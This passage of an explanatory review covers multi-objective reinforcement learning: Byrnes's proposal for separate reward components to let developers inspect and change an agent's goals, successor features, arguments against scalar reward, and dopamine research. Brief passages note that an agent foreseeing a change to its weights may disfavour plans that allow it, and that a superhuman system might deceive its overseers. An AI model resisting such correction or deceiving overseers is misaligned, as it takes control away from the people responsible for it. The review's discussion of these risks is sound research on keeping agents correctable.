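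All 54 models had a single output, so the study cannot show what separate heads would have changed. Researchers could easily extend the study by training a fourth model from the same starting point and on the same data, with one head for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They could then check whether fewer of its neurons serve both goals.

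## Does keeping components separate let people change what an agent pursues?

A designer may discover after training that one part of an agent's reward was a mistake. Byrnes's essay *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* considers this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes expects training such a system from scratch to take a year or more, so its developers would want to correct the reward without starting over.

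An ordinary critic's estimates adjust gradually after a reward is corrected. Suppose the delivery robot needs ten steps to reach a shelf where it always receives a penalty, and its owner then removes the penalty. With one-step updates, the first run corrects only the estimate for the last step, and the second run corrects the one before it. The estimate for the first step does not change until the tenth run. Byrnes compares this to a person who suddenly gets no pleasure from being admired. The person would soon stop telling jokes, but might go on watching football for months, because that habit led to admiration less directly.

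### Byrnes's proposal

The proposed agent differs from a standard one in its rewards and its critic, but its policy learns in the same way:

1. The agent receives each reward component separately instead of their sum.
2. The critic learns a value for each component, using the usual update rule.
3. When the agent compares options, it adds up the component values.
4. The agent also adds up the errors in its component predictions, and the total trains the policy as before.

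Byrnes says that none of this changes the agent's behaviour. Laroche and colleagues showed that this is exactly true for agents that store a separate number for every state and action, but it is only roughly true for neural networks whose heads share layers.

One promised benefit of keeping components separate is that people can see which component a plan's high value comes from, even when the connection is indirect. For example, they could tell whether an AI system rates a plan highly because it would carry out yesterday's instruction or last week's.

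Keeping components separate also lets developers change what the agent pursues by leaving a component out of the sum. The agent then immediately compares options without it. In the robot example, the loading bay (8 for parcels, −3 for damage) and the corridor (5 and 0) tie at 5. If the developers drop the damage component, the totals become 8 and 5, and the robot heads for the loading bay at its next decision. A single-head critic has only the two 5s, so it would have to learn the new totals from experience.

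Byrnes guessed that the extra outputs would increase computation by a few percent. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a larger slowdown, especially with the repair for conflicting gradients. Their networks were small, so the extra outputs might slow a large one proportionally less, but the repair needs a separate gradient for every component in a network of any size.

### What new weights change at once

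The new totals of 8 and 5 are still based on the robot's old behaviour. Suppose the robot could also leave the corridor for a cramped storeroom. Clearing the storeroom would bring 20 in parcels and −30 in damage, so the trained robot turns round whenever it enters. The component values for entering are about 4 for parcels and 0 for damage. The parcel value is slightly less than the corridor's 5 because of the detour. When the owner drops the damage component, entering scores 4 and staying scores 5, so the robot stays in the corridor, although a robot that ignored damage could collect 20 by clearing the storeroom.

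When the weights on the reward components change, an agent that keeps a separate value for each component can calculate the value of its current behaviour under the new weights without relearning it, but it still has to learn any new behaviour it needs.

How soon the weights affect behaviour also depends on how the agent chooses its actions:

| How the agent chooses | Effect of new weights before any further training |
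|---|---|
| It takes the action with the highest weighted total, like a drQ agent | Its choices can change at the next step |
| A learned policy suggests options and the totals decide between them, as Byrnes proposes | It can reject its old favourites at once, but the policy keeps suggesting them |
| A separate actor chooses, as in SAC-D and PPO | None |

Byrnes acknowledges that old habits would persist. The person who no longer enjoys admiration would still think of jokes, and might sometimes tell one automatically, but would find the idea unappealing after a moment's thought. Byrnes thinks this is probably enough for safety, because an AI system would almost certainly consult its value function while forming a new and dangerous plan.

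That argument holds only for agents that use their value estimates to choose actions. A robot trained with PPO no longer uses its critic after training, so removing a component from the critic would not change the robot's behavior.

A commenter on the essay objected that some agents already adapt immediately. An agent that plans with a model of its environment can look ahead, see that the old reward is gone and choose something else. Psychologists use this difference to study mice. A mouse that changes its route as soon as the reward at the end of a maze changes is probably planning, while one that has to reach the end several times first is probably relying on learned values. Byrnes did not fully agree, because the term "model-based" covers many different designs.

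Repeatedly changing the weights can also damage the component values. In *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2025) simulated an agent that collects two kinds of juice whose importance keeps switching. When the agent learned by Sarsa, its value for the first juice became unreliable while it pursued the second. An agent pursuing the second juice gets less of the first, so a lower value for the first may be accurate for its current behaviour but is a poor guide when the priorities switch back.

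Mahajan and Seymour propose an alternative in which the agent learns each juice's value as if it were going to pursue that juice, with a penalty for straying too far from a default policy. These values stayed stable in the simulation. Adding values that assume different behaviour normally gives the wrong total, as it did in HRA. Their method avoids this error if the designer combines the rewards with a weighted softmax, a smooth version of the maximum, instead of a sum.

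### Successor features

Other commenters told Byrnes that researchers had already developed a method for handling changes in reward. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) describes each step of an agent's experience by a list of features, φ, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The successor features, ψ, are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect under a policy π. If the features are reward components, the successor features are the component values, and the value of an action under any weights w is their weighted sum, ψ · w. The name comes from the successor representation, an older idea in which an agent predicts how often it will visit each state.

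If the policy is fixed, changing the weights on the reward components requires no new experience. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) proves that one run of data can give a single error guarantee covering all weights up to a chosen size. In its example, a company with a fixed policy for restocking inventory can decide how much each kind of cost matters after collecting the data.

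To get better behaviour as well, Barreto and colleagues store several policies, each trained with different weights, along with the successor features of each. When the weights change, the agent recalculates the value of every action under every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

This rule resembles HRA's, but it takes the maximum over whole policies rather than components. Suppose an agent at the two exits has one stored policy that leaves by the left exit and another that leaves by the right. Waiting a step is worth 0.9 under either policy, because each policy uses only one exit. Leaving is worth 1, so the agent leaves.

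Barreto and colleagues prove that, under the new weights, the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy, apart from a loss that depends on errors in the estimates. If no estimate is off by more than ε, that loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Suppose the delivery robot had also stored a policy that was trained without the damage penalty and clears out the storeroom. When the owner drops the damage component, entering scores 20 under that policy, so the robot goes in.

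The guaranteed result can be worse than the best possible one. If damage counts half, clearing the storeroom is worth 20 − 15 = 5, the same as staying in the corridor. Picking up only the easy parcels might bring 12 in parcels and −8 in damage, which would be worth 12 − 4 = 8. Neither stored policy does this, because picking up only the easy parcels was not the best plan under either set of training weights. The robot is therefore guaranteed only 5.

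A second theorem limits how much the agent can lose compared with the best policy for the new weights:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here $w_j$ are the weights used to train the stored policies, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature list at any step. With γ = 0.9, $\phi_{\max}$ = 1 and exact estimates, if the damage weight rises from 1 to 1.05, the agent's total reward falls at most 1 short of the best possible. If the weight rises from 1 to 2, the limit is 20, which is almost useless because no policy could earn more than about 22 in total. The theorem therefore gives a much stronger guarantee for small adjustments than for large ones.

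In one experiment, agents had to reach a goal through four rooms while picking up some of three kinds of object and avoiding others. The reward for each kind changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average reward of a method that reused old policies without successor features, and that method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. The agents kept learning during each task, so the result shows faster adaptation over thousands of steps, not an instant change of goal.

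In another experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach four of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other eight. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so it had been learning values for those eight throughout training. Designers who want to change an agent's goals later would likewise have to anticipate the relevant components. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the need to choose features in advance as one of two main limitations of successor features, because the chosen features may miss something important. The other is that successor features cannot directly produce the best policy for an arbitrary new reward.

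*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) later relaxed the requirements somewhat. It showed that the rewards from actual tasks can serve as the features, and it extended the guarantees to new rewards that are not an exact weighted sum of those features.

### Changing a weight during training

If the agent is still training when the weights change, its policy can adapt too. This happened when MacGlashan and colleagues temporarily reduced the penalty for falling in Bipedal Walker. The penalty's weight rose smoothly from 0.01 and was close to its normal value of 1 after a million training steps. From early in training, the forward reward influenced the robots' actions more than the penalty did under this schedule.

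Separate heads suit this kind of schedule because each head predicts its component's unweighted return. When the weight on falling rises from 0.01 to 1, the critic's targets for falling change only as the robot begins to behave differently. A single-head critic would have to relearn its estimates each time the weight rose, even if the robot walked as before.

The experiment did not test whether this advantage matters in practice. A designer can also gradually raise a penalty for a single-head agent, but MacGlashan and colleagues did not try the schedule on one.

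### Is a single number enough?

Some researchers think agents should always receive their reward components separately. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue that a scalar reward, meaning a single number, is both too limited and unsafe. They were responding to *Reward is Enough* (2021), in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a single reward could give rise to all the abilities associated with intelligence.

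Part of their case is that when designers add up weighted components to get a single reward, as they usually do, some policies are not the best choice under any weights. Suppose the delivery robot has three possible policies: staying in the corridor (5 for parcels, 0 for damage), clearing the storeroom (20 and −30), and a cautious visit to the storeroom (9 and −12). If the weight on parcels is 1, the cautious visit beats the corridor only if the weight on damage is below 0.33, and it beats clearing the storeroom only if that weight is above 0.61. No weight satisfies both conditions. But an owner who wanted as many parcels as possible without exceeding 15 in damage would choose the cautious visit.

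They also argue that learning several policies helps when priorities change. If fuel becomes much more expensive, a self-driving car trained on a fixed mixture of travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use has to learn a new policy. A car that had already learned suitable policies for many different mixtures could switch immediately. This requires more than Byrnes's proposal does, because the car needs several policies as well as several values. Byrnes left out multiple policies, expecting them to require several times the resources for little extra safety.

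The safety argument begins with an example from *Reward is Enough*, in which an agent earns a point for every round pebble it collects. Silver and his co-authors suggest that it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help, or even build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues consider such an agent dangerous because it pursues one goal without limit and has no reason to protect anything else. They would add reward components for concerns such as safety and law. They also want agents to hand a decision back to people when they are unsure how to trade off their goals, such as when a parrot gets loose in an automated factory.

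These are good reasons to reward more than one thing, but a weighted sum can include safety and law too. Listing components separately is also no safer than summing them if the list omits something important. The stronger safety argument is that people can examine and revise the trade-offs. In their preprint, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) describe a cycle in which the agent learns policies for many sets of priorities, selects one and carries it out. An overseer reviews the results and adjusts the priorities. They concede that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow, and that their approach would not guarantee control over it.

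Vamplew and colleagues also think an agent trained on a single number could develop separate rewards internally. They point out that evolution selected animals for reproductive success alone but produced hunger, thirst and many other drives. They consider it more practical to build the components in, so their case for separate rewards does not depend on single-head agents merging the components.

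### One scale with adjustable weights

A natural reply to Vamplew and colleagues is that any fixed rule for combining several values into one number is itself a single objective. An agent that computes the values V and then picks the option with the highest S(V) is maximising S(V), however complicated S is. Byrnes accepts this, and bases the case for separate values on people's ability to inspect V and to change S while the agent is running, which a single objective cannot provide.

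An agent can therefore keep separate component values and still rank every outcome on one scale, as the robot does when it adds 8 and −3. If the owner changes the weights, the robot switches to a different complete ranking. Keeping the components separate gives the agent no reason to favor such a change. An agent that can foresee the change may judge its consequences by the current weights, and so give a low value to plans that allow it.

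Byrnes suggests that the rule for combining components need not be a sum. For instance, the agent could use the minimum of the components, so that it takes an action only if the action scores well on every component. The minimum is still one number, so it still ranks all options, but a large gain on one component can no longer make up for a loss on another.

The minimum rule would work badly for the delivery robot. The damage value is never above 0 and the parcel value is never below it, so the minimum is always the damage value. Taking the corridor and standing still would both score 0, so the rule would not favor one over the other. The designer would first have to put the components on comparable scales, for instance by measuring each one against the result of doing nothing.

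Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that rules other than sums also make learning harder, partly because the agent may need to keep track of what it has already earned. Suppose its goal is to maximise the smaller of two totals, and it has earned 8 on the first component and nothing on the second. It should now concentrate on the second. With a sum, past rewards don't affect the choice because they add the same amount to every option.

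The agent's choice can also depend on whether it applies the rule before or after averaging over possible outcomes. The order makes no difference for a sum, but it can for a minimum. Suppose one policy brings totals of 10 and 0 on half its runs and 0 and 10 on the other half, while another always brings 4 and 4. The first policy averages 5 on each component, so the minimum of its averages is 5, but its minimum on every run is 0. The second policy's minimum is 4 either way. An agent that uses component values in the ordinary way compares averages and chooses the first policy. That would be a mistake if the two components were the welfare of two people and the chosen policy would be run only once.

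The robot could leave some options unranked only with a rule that doesn't rank every pair, such as the component-by-component comparison that made the loading bay and the corridor incomparable.

### Several value signals in the brain

Byrnes later added to the essay that the human brain works roughly this way, and recent research on dopamine offers partial support. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that, in the standard theory, signals the difference between expected and actual reward. Mahajan and Seymour cite evidence that different dopamine circuits carry separate value signals for food, water and threats, but they also hold that the brain needs a single final quantity to make a choice. Vamplew and colleagues add that the value of food recorded in one region at the front of the brain rises with hunger, much as if the weight on food had increased. Other findings fit less well. In one part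 of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine signals, some studies find responses to threats even when nothing unpleasant follows. Others find signals that reflect how unexpected an action was, regardless of reward. Separate values for each kind of reward do not explain this second finding. Mahajan and Seymour explain it with their penalty for departing from a default policy, but they have tested that account only in simulations. A single dopamine signal for all rewards therefore looks unlikely, but the evidence does not show that the brain adds up its values as Byrnes's agent would.
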